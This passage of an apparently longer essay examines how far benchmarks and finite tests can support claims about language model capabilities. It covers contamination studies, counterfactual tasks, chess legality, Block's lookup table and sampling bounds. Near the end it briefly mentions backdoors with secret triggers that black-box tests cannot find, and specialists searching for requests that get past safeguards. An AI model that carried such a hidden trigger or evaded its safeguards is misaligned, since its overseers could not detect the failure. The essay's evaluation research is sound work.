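Much of the early evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best models answered more than 95% of them correctly, and many researchers suspected contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without using language models.

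The comparison is useful only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team put most of its effort into matching them. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. It also discarded problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. To check the match, the team showed groups of five problems, four old and one new, to 19 people and rewarded them for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

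The models with the largest gaps scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower on the new problems at nearly every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. Contamination had inflated the score of Phi-2, which had a gap of 6 points. But Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, whereas a model that could only recite memorized answers would have solved almost none.

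Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled each template 50 times. In a further version, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

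| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The gaps for new names and numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them statistically significant, but their test treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. Critics replied that this score also comes from a sample. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant on the critics' assumptions. The original score was on the high side of the new scores for 21 of the 25 models, but these 21 results are not independent, because every model took the same 100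 problems and would have scored higher on them if the original numbers happened to be easy.

The new numbers produced slightly more three-digit answers, so harder sums might explain some of the drop. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked this by separating logical errors from arithmetic errors. When the numbers changed, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points for Mistral 7B. They rose by only about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell by 2 points for two other small models. So some small models probably relied on the original problems, but not all did.

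The irrelevant sentences had a much larger effect, too large for its statistical significance to be in doubt. But without human scores, it is hard to say how much of the drop to attribute to the models. School problems rarely contain useless facts, so a reader may reasonably assume that every sentence matters. One altered problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but some adults would probably hesitate.

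Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding conditions that did affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills. This doesn't test invariance as defined here, because the solution gains a step, but the results do show how quickly models were improving. With two extra conditions, Gemma 2 9B scored 41.8% and o1-preview scored 94.0%. The paper suggested that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. That conclusion was already doubtful for o1-preview, the strongest model tested, and it is a poor guide to later systems.

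### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu and colleagues made deeper changes, creating "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks by altering a rule that people normally take for granted. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It correctly predicted a Python program's output 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% when lists were numbered from one instead of zero. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

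A model might fail such a test because it overlooked the new rule. To check, the team asked each model much simpler questions that also depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it had mostly understood the instruction.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the gap. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. When GPT-4 answered without written reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. If distance from base 10 were the problem, GPT-4 should have done best in bases 9 and 11.

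But 16 worked examples cut the gap from about 60 points to under 12, with GPT-4 scoring 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasize the gap that remained, but someone who had claimed that GPT-4 could not add in base 9 would have to emphasize the 88.4%. The team concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, partly because models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones.

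In one of the 11 tasks, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move chess opening was legal. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares.

### Rare positions in chess

Chess suits this kind of test because a computer can check every move and databases show which positions are common. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 500 common, 500 unusual and 500 random positions. The study was first released in January 2026 and has since been extended. Each common position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The unusual positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. A program created the random positions by scattering the kings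 and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. Each model received the position as a line of text and recommended a move.

| Share of moves that were legal | Common | Unusual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same decline. Gemini's moves were illegal in 0.2% of common positions and 51.6% of random ones. Claude's were illegal in 2.2% and 72.0%, though 200 of its answers on random positions hit a length limit. Without those answers, its rate on random positions was 54.3%.

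The moves also got worse. Pleiss and colleagues used a strong chess program to measure how much value each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and they scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 12 centipawns in common positions and 299 in random ones. Good moves may simply be harder to find on a chaotic board, and no human players took the test. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialist program that learned by playing against itself, had average losses of about 4 to 54 across the three sets of positions.

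The study therefore puts more weight on legality, since the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move was in check in 54.0% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the common positions, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all of its remaining failures came from positions with a check.

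For weaker models, rarity seems to matter even without checks. In positions without a check, GPT-4o made illegal moves 32.7% of the time in the unusual set and 51.7% in the random one. Responding to check is one of the rules, so GPT-5's failures count against a claim that it can apply the rules everywhere. They are weaker evidence about whether rarity was the cause, because the common set contained only two positions with a check. A better comparison would use the same number of positions with a check in every set.

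Pleiss and colleagues suspect that written reasoning mainly helps a model exploit what it already knows, because reasoning reduced the average loss by a smaller proportion in random positions than in the others. The legality figures suggest that reasoning does more than that. It raised GPT-5's share of legal moves on random boards from 35.0% to 87.6%, and it is hard to see what the model could have recalled about positions that had almost certainly never occurred.

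### The dispute over letter strings

In a 2023 study, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 solved analogies about as well as people. They credited the model with "a very general capacity" to find patterns without worked examples.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter puzzles like those in the study were available online, so GPT-3 might have trained on them. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and they widened the step between letters from one place to two. If x y l k becomes x y l b in this alphabet, then t n j r should become t n j a, because a is two places after r. Before they tested any people, they showed the new problems to Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too. But the accuracy of 121 students stayed high, while GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem.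 It did well on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the question.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually, by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing letters with symbols. Average accuracy on the simplest problems, across all the alphabets, was 75.4% for people, 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. The models' accuracy dropped most with symbols. On the hardest problems, accuracy didn't change much, but only because it was low throughout, at 26.0% for people and 19.5% for GPT-4.

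Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids with one missing entry, another kind of problem from the original study. Webb and his co-authors had always left the bottom-right corner blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's went from 71.5% to 77.1%. When they replaced the digits with symbols, neither GPT-4's accuracy nor people's changed much. A tester who had tried only symbols would have found GPT-4 roughly invariant and missed the drop caused by moving the blank.

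Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, responded to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They agreed that GPT-4 did badly with a shuffled alphabet, but thought the critics had measured counting instead of analogical reasoning. Finding the letter two places after r in an unfamiliar alphabet requires locating r in a list and counting along it. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so GPT-4 might have understood the analogy and then miscounted.

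To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run short programs. It used them to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and its accuracy was then not significantly different from that of people. It did equally well with a second alphabet the team had just made up. In one type of problem, it failed to use a program to measure the step between letters and got nine out of ten wrong. These results fit the explanation that counting was the obstacle.

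Some of the improvement might have come from GPT-4 writing out its reasoning. It usually did so at length when it had the programs, but without them it had to give only its answer. The test with programs also had only 120 problems. GPT-4 got 50 of them wrong, so its accuracy was about 58%, plus or minus about 9 points. Failing to find a difference from people in a sample that small is weak evidence that there was none.

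Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet, and the models usually could. That makes the counting explanation less convincing for problems with a step of one, although naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of positions through a whole puzzle.

The critics refuted one version of the claim, that GPT-3 could solve these puzzles in any alphabet without help. Webb and colleagues gave real but limited support to another, that GPT-4 could find the relation once something else did the counting. Both sides used the phrase "analogical reasoning" without agreeing beforehand whether it included finding one's place in a list. A fairer test would print a number beside each letter for both people and models, and allow written reasoning with and without the programs.

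### When a change adds difficulty

The argument about counting applies to many other tests. An altered task often requires something extra, which psychologists call an auxiliary task demand, and a system may fail for that reason alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. A musician looking for the fifth note of a tune in a new key may recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues also doubt that there is always an objective measure of difficulty.

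Testers can reduce the problem by testing the extra requirement separately or by removing it. If a model fails the letter puzzles but can reliably count along the alphabet, counting is unlikely to explain the failure. If its score recovers when the letters come with numbers, counting probably caused the failure. Neither step is foolproof, because a new control can introduce a new difference. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* gives an example from research on infants. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill. Critics noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and when they moved the bounce, the babies' preference moved with it. The original team then found fault with the critics' puppets. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

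### Comparing the gap with people's

People are not perfectly invariant either. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, human accuracy dropped substantially on moderately difficult puzzles when symbols replaced letters. A gap between a model's scores on two versions of a test is therefore hard to interpret until people have taken the same two versions under similar conditions. The relevant measure is then how much more the model's accuracy drops than people's does.

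> net gap = the model's gap − people's gap

When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the number grids, GPT-4 lost 33.3 points and people gained 5.6, a net gap of about 39 points. Few results are so clear. In a hypothetical test of 400 items, each with an original and a changed version, a model's score falls from 95% to 70%. People give 400 answers to each version, and their score falls from 90% to 70%. The model loses 25 points and people lose 20, so the net gap is 5 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the net gap combines the uncertainty of all four scores.

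> √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 400] ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The 95% range runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the model may be less robust than people, or there may be no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true net gap of 5 points, the testers would need about 1,750 answers for each of the four scores. They would need fewer if they compared the same items before and after the change, and more if each person answered many questions, since answers from one person tend to resemble each other.

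Even the choice of scale can change the conclusion. The model's odds of a correct answer fell from 19 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and people's fell from 9 to 1 to the same 2.3 to 1. That is a drop by a factor of about 8 for the model and about 4 for people, a difference that would pass the usual test of significance. An enthusiast could report the drops in percentage points, while a sceptic could report them in odds. Either could also mention that the model and the people ended up equally accurate. The evidential threshold should therefore specify the scale as well as the size of gap that would count against the claim.

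Hodel and West think human scores should have a more limited role. They point out that adults would do better than children on these puzzles, but that would not show that children cannot reason by analogy. They used their students only to confirm that the altered problems were solvable. This caution is sensible when the claim is that a model has some ability to do a task. But a claim that a model does as well as people, like the one that began the dispute over letter strings, needs the full comparison.

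### Training on the changes

Once testers publish a set of changes, developers can produce practice problems with the same changes. A small gap between scores on the original and altered problems may then mean only that the model has trained on altered problems too, so the objection about dense coverage in training data would also apply to them. Wu and colleagues warn that they cannot know how often their altered tasks already appeared in training data.

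Keeping test items secret helps for a while. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They also held back some problems entirely, in case the rest leaked when they tested commercial models over the internet. Generating new items at the time of the test helps too. For example, the 26 letters of the alphabet can be shuffled in about 4 × 10^26 ways, too many for any developer to cover. But a developer can still give a model practice with shuffled alphabets in general.

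That kind of practice may not carry over to other changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 mini on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two extra conditions. A result from one small model is weak evidence, but it suggests keeping at least one type of change hidden until the test as a precaution.

### A pattern that would support a claim

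The chess study is a good basis for an example because chess has exact rules. Suppose a developer claims that a model can apply those rules to any legal position on a standard board. To support the claim, the model would have to make legal moves in at least 99% of common positions and at least 99% of unusual and random ones, with equal numbers of checks in each set and the board described in more than one notation. It should also respond when the rules change. If the tester announces that knights now move like bishops, a model that keeps playing ordinary chess is repeating a habit. Competent human players should take the same test to show that 99% is achievable when the board looks like nonsense.

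GPT-5 with moderate reasoning meets part of this standard. It made legal moves in every common and unusual position and in 99.1% of the random positions without a check, but in only 78.1% of the random positions with one. A tester who had required 99% on every set would have rejected the claim as stated. The same figures would support a claim limited to positions without a check, which someone could then test on new boards.

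If a later model passes the whole test, neither reciting known games nor using a template that only fits ordinary positions could explain the result. But its developer might have trained it on millions of random boards. That makes no difference to someone who wants a chess partner, but it matters a great deal to anyone who takes the result as evidence that the model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a written description. That is a different claim, and testing it requires a game the developer could not have prepared for. Testers also cannot try every kind of change.

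## What a finite number of tests can establish

A tester who cannot try every case has to infer how a model would do on the rest. Ned Block made the best-known philosophical argument against relying on such tests in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued that even sensible answers in every case would not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that could hold an hour's conversation on any subject by looking up its replies in a table.

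### Block's table

A judge types messages to the machine for up to an hour, as in Turing's imitation game. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

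Block's target was the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. His argument has five steps.

1. If that view is right, anything that can reply sensibly to every possible series of messages is intelligent.
2. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a complete table of sensible ones is logically possible.
3. A machine with this table could reply sensibly to anything a judge typed during the hour.
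4. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block defends the fourth step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who finds this out will stop crediting Jones with the moves.

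McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects the fourth step. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle rewrite it as a table that gives the same replies, much as software tools rewrite programs to make them faster. Anyone who attributed thoughts to the original program would need a reason to deny them to the table.

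For capability claims, the second step matters more. A complete table is the extreme case of verbatim recall, and if real systems could contain one, no series of passed tests would rule out memorization. Block knew the table would be enormous. He put the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10^15, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argued that his opponents were defining intelligence, and that a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition.

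### Shieber's reply

Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) grants that such a machine is conceivable and asks what a pass would show about machines that could physically exist. It answers by combining a statistical argument with a limit on storage.

The statistical argument generalizes from a sample of conversations to all possible ones. Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible series of messages. If a judge draws k series at random, the probability that the machine handles more than three quarters of them is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that handles more than three quarters of a large random sample can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible series, including untested ones.

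Shieber then calculates how much storage a machine would need to do this by looking up replies. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible series of messages roughly doubles with every character the judge adds. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the observable universe at no more than 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure. Since log₂(10^200) is about 664, the table would exceed that capacity once the judge's messages reached about 660 characters, or 130 words, which take about 40 seconds to say at a normal speaking rate.

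*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined the limit to 36.6 seconds, or 26.9 seconds after allowing time for signals to cross the machine. Assuming a universe ten times as old adds only 0.6 seconds to the 36.6-second limit, because each extra character doubles the size of the table. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds.

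The same arithmetic puts a much tighter limit on a real language model. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 2.9 × 10^10 bits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 35, so a complete table would run out after 35 characters, or roughly seven words. If such a model handles long questions drawn at random from a wide range, it cannot be relying on a complete table of answers.

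### What the reply leaves open

Shieber's calculation rules out complete tables, but a system might pass with a small table and some shortcuts, as Block had suggested. McDermott objects that the shortcuts would have to handle nearly every message. Even if a judge can type only 500 characters at a time, mostly in the 10,000 most common English words, about 3 × 10^367 messages are possible in a single turn. Replacing a table of that size with something that fits in a computer would require real progress in artificial intelligence.

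Shieber's argument is a good answer to someone who thinks a trivial program could pass an unrestricted Turing test. It helps less with narrower claims, because template filling, for instance, also needs far less storage than a complete table. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

The statistical argument also depends on the judge drawing messages at random from everything a person might type, but real judges choose their questions. Shieber points out that a judge who follows up on earlier answers could in theory expose an impostor much sooner. But if a developer can predict what judges will ask, a modest table may be enough. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might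 ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, although people who set out to probe the program were rarely fooled for long.

A transcript of a successful test is much better evidence for the judge than for anyone else, because the judge knows whether the questions were unpredictable. Other readers have to trust that nobody limited the conversation to topics the machine could handle, as in a rigged demonstration.

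### Relative to which tester?

Weizenbaum's program could pass with one judge and fail with another, so reporting that it passed means little without describing the judge. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, build this into the definition of a successful test. They start from the idea of pseudorandomness in computer science. A tossed coin is random enough for someone who can only watch it, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. They argue that claiming a model has a capability likewise makes sense only relative to a stated evaluator.

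The evaluator asks the model a series of questions, possibly choosing each based on earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the model. The analysis compares this decision with how the evaluator treats an ideal source of acceptable answers.

> distinction = | probability that the evaluator accepts the model − probability that it accepts the ideal source |

An evaluator cannot tell a model from the ideal source if the distinction, the difference between how often the evaluator accepts each, is no more than some small number ε. For example, a test that accepts the ideal source every time and the model 97% of the time has a distinction of 0.03. A specialist who asks follow-up questions might also accept the ideal source every time but accept the same model only 60% of the time, a distinction of 0.40. Murty and colleagues use "pseudointelligent" only for a training method that reliably produces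 models the evaluator cannot distinguish from the ideal, across a whole class of capabilities.

Murty and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a capability should also describe the evaluator's resources, such as its example questions, computing power and number of rounds of questioning. As developers spend more on models, they should also spend more on evaluators. A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator by this standard because its questions don't depend on earlier answers. The researchers leave for later work the problem of how many questions an evaluator needs.

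### Average performance

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) address that problem for black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Their answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or every case.

Claims about averages are easier to test. If a developer claims that a model correctly answers 90% of the questions a company's customers ask, a tester can draw some of those questions at random and count the correct answers. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample, whatever kind of model produced the answers. But the result applies only to questions drawn in the same way, and another company's customers may ask about different things.

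Suppose the claim covers m companies, and the tester wants every estimate to be within ε of the truth. If the companies' questions have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε², because results from one company reveal nothing about the others. If the questions overlap, the tester can draw from a common pool and reuse each result. A question that is twice as common at one company as in the pool counts double in that company's estimate. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

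> (1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. V measures how badly the companies' questions fit a common pool. To find it, the tester averages the squares of each company's weights over the pool, takes the largest of these averages, and chooses the pool that makes it as small as possible. The result is 1 + V. If all the companies receive the same mix of questions, every weight is 1 and V is 0. If m companies have no questions in common, 1 + V equals m and sharing saves nothing.

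For example, suppose 50 companies each have customers whose questions are spread evenly over half of a common bank. The tester wants all 50 estimates to be within 5 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives about 1,520 questions per company if each is tested separately, or 76,000 in all. If the companies share one pool of questions, no weight exceeds 2, and about 6,100 questions are enough for all 50 estimates.

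The saving depends on knowing how common each question is at each company. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski assume the tester knows this, but developers often do not know how people will use a new model, and usage changes over time.

### Claims that a model never fails

Sampling is much less useful for a claim that a model never fails. Suppose a developer claims that a model can add any two whole numbers below 2^20 (a little over a million). There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible pairs. The model might get all of them right except the 2,001 pairs in which the first number is 417,203 and the second is from 50,000 to 52,000.

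Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that black-box tests need an enormous number of questions to reliably find failures like these. In their theorem, n is the number of binary digits in each input, T is the number of questions and M is a number of failures.

> If T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2), no black-box test with T questions can reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 2M + 1.

"Reliably" means with a success rate of at least two thirds, whichever model the tester receives. The theorem follows from a game in which someone tosses a coin out of the tester's sight. If it lands heads, the tester receives a model that never fails. If it lands tails, the model fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, at a place chosen at random. Each question has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2^n of landing in the block, so the chance that any of the T questions lands in it is at most about one in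 four.

If the questions miss the block, the tester sees only correct answers, just as with the perfect model. A tester who then declares the model perfect will be wrong whenever the coin landed tails and the questions missed, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. A tester who declares it faulty will be wrong whenever the coin landed heads, which is half the time. Either way, the error rate is above one third. Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not help, since every answer before the first failure is correct.

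With n = 40 and M = 1,000, the limit is 2^38/2,001, or about 137 million questions. Even that many would not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 2,001 pairs. Testing a claim about the average error rate takes far fewer questions. If a model were wrong on at least 0.1% of pairs, its chance of getting 3,000 random pairs right would be at most 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 correct answers out of 3,000 support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But 0.1% of all the pairs is 1.1 billion, so the same result is compatible with about a billion wrong sums.

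These numbers are small by the standards of language models. Forty binary digits can store only about five characters of ordinary text, and each further character multiplies the limit by 256.

The theorem shows that a tester needs some reason, apart from the results, to think that the model being tested doesn't fail on an arbitrary block of sums. It doesn't show that real models fail this way. But the tester can't rule out such a fault as too complex, because adding it to a correct program only requires checking whether the input lies between two numbers. Real failures can also cluster, as GPT-5's illegal chess moves did in positions with a check. And someone can plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski proved their theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and expect similar results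 for the kind of neural network behind language models.

### When a few tests are enough

A tester who knows how a model works can sometimes reach certainty with very few questions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give the example of parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if certain positions in a string of binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. For example, a parity function that uses the first and third positions outputs 1 for 100 and 0 for 101.

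Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. One of them must depend on a position that the other ignores, so changing the digit there changes only one function's output. If two inputs differ only in that digit, the functions therefore agree on one and disagree on the other. If a model computes the wrong parity function, each random question has a 50% chance of exposing the error, and the chance that the model answers 20 such questions correctly is less than one in a million.

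The tester can do even better by choosing the questions. If the inputs have 40 digits, the tester can ask about the 40 strings that contain a single 1. Each answer shows whether the function depends on the digit in that position, so 40 answers determine what the model will do on all 1.1 trillion inputs.

That certainty depends on knowing that the model computes some parity function. Black-box tests cannot establish this, because a model could behave like a parity function on every input except those in a small hidden block. The tester needs other evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal workings.

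### Evidence from inside a model

The best-studied example is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a 113-hour "clock" and then worked out its method from its parameters. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but with only one layer.

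It had learned to represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. To add a and b, it combined the sines and cosines of their angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

> cos(ωa + ωb) = cos ωa × cos ωb − sin ωa × sin ωb

where ω is a whole number of full turns divided by 113. The result corresponds to turning the hand by a and then by b. If the hand passes the top of the clock, it starts again from zero, as modular addition requires. The network used several values of ω at once. To check this account, the researchers measured how well the network did when they removed these components, and how well it did when they removed everything else.

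The researchers could also see the method develop during training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the network first memorized its training examples, then gradually formed the components of the general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. It became good at unseen sums only in this last stage. A black-box test before then would have suggested that it had only memorized, although much of the general method was already in place.

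*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this result to respond to the charge that language models only store data and apply shallow rules. The result shows that training can replace memorized answers with a general method. But the network had one layer and was trained on one task, so the result is weak evidence about how a large language model does any particular task.

Even for this network, the internal evidence falls short of a guarantee. A hidden block of failures would be very hard to explain if the network used only the trigonometric method, because the same rotation handles every sum. But the researchers checked their account partly by measuring performance, which a small component affecting only a few sums might barely change. This network has only 113² = 12,769 possible sums, so anyone can test them all. If there were a trillion, someone would have to prove that no other part of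 the network could change an answer to rule out hidden failures.

Researchers can also miss a general method that a model does use. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every available frequency, which suggested a much less orderly process. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of analysing them with mathematics suited to addition. A more suitable representation showed that a network converted multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Failing to find a general method inside a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks one. Findings about one network also may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different method for the same task.

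*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about how language models work, describes Memorization Sinks, a 2025 method by Ghosal and colleagues. During training, each text activates its own set of "memorization neurons", so memorized material collects in those neurons. Developers can then remove it more easily without damaging the model's general abilities.

This method could help settle some disputes about memorization. A tester could remove the neurons for a benchmark's questions and run the benchmark again. If the score held up, it would be hard to maintain that the model was recalling answers verbatim. The model might still be filling in a template, because a template learned from thousands of texts need not be stored with any one of them. The method also has to be part of the original training, so outsiders cannot apply it to a finished commercial model. A good score after the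 removal would still be an average, so it would not show that the model never fails.

### Average or worst case

An evidential threshold has to state whether the claim concerns average or worst-case performance. For the addition task, the difference between the two is very large, assuming the model always gives the same answer to the same sum.

| Claim about adding two numbers below 2^20 | Evidence that would support it |
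|---|---|
| It is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of random pairs | 3,000 random pairs without an error, for 95% confidence |
| It is wrong on fewer than one random pair in a million | 3 million random pairs without an error, for 95% confidence |
| It is never wrong when both numbers are below 100 | All 10,000 such pairs without an error |
| It is never wrong | All 1.1 trillion pairs without an error, or a proof that covers them |

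A threshold for an average must also specify how the tester will draw the cases. Most numbers below 2^20 have six digits, so a random sample consists largely of sums of large numbers. A model that got every sum of two numbers below 100 wrong, but every other sum right, would almost certainly pass the test in the first row, since the chance that 3,000 random pairs include even one such sum is about 1 in 37,000. If people will mostly use the model to add small numbers, the threshold should require a separate sample of those sums.

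The appropriate kind of claim depends partly on who will choose the inputs. If users asked the model with 2,001 failures to add a billion random pairs a day, it would make about two mistakes daily, which many of them would accept. But an attacker who discovered the faulty block could make it fail every time. A low average failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist people trying to make it misbehave.

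When neither exhaustive testing nor a proof is possible, the threshold can limit the claim to what a specified evaluator can find, as Murty and colleagues recommend. For example, a developer might claim that five outside specialists, with two weeks and a million queries each, will not find a request that gets past the model's safeguards. If they find one, the claim is false. If they don't, the result supports a claim about attackers with similar skill and resources, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

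## Why a criterion fixed in advance carries more weight

The developer could also wait until the five specialists finish before announcing how long the search needed to be. The model, the search and the result would be the same. If the specialists found no way past the safeguards, that either supports the claim or it doesn't, so it is not obvious why the timing of the announcement should matter.

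Philosophers have argued about this puzzle since the nineteenth century. They call it prediction when a theory came before the result it fits, and accommodation when someone built the theory to fit a known result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early exchange between William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the support comes from this reason, so a mere guess gains no support from being made early.

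Some modern statisticians reach the same conclusion from the likelihood principle. Under this principle, a result favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B to the extent that it is more probable if A is true than if B is true.

> strength of evidence = probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true

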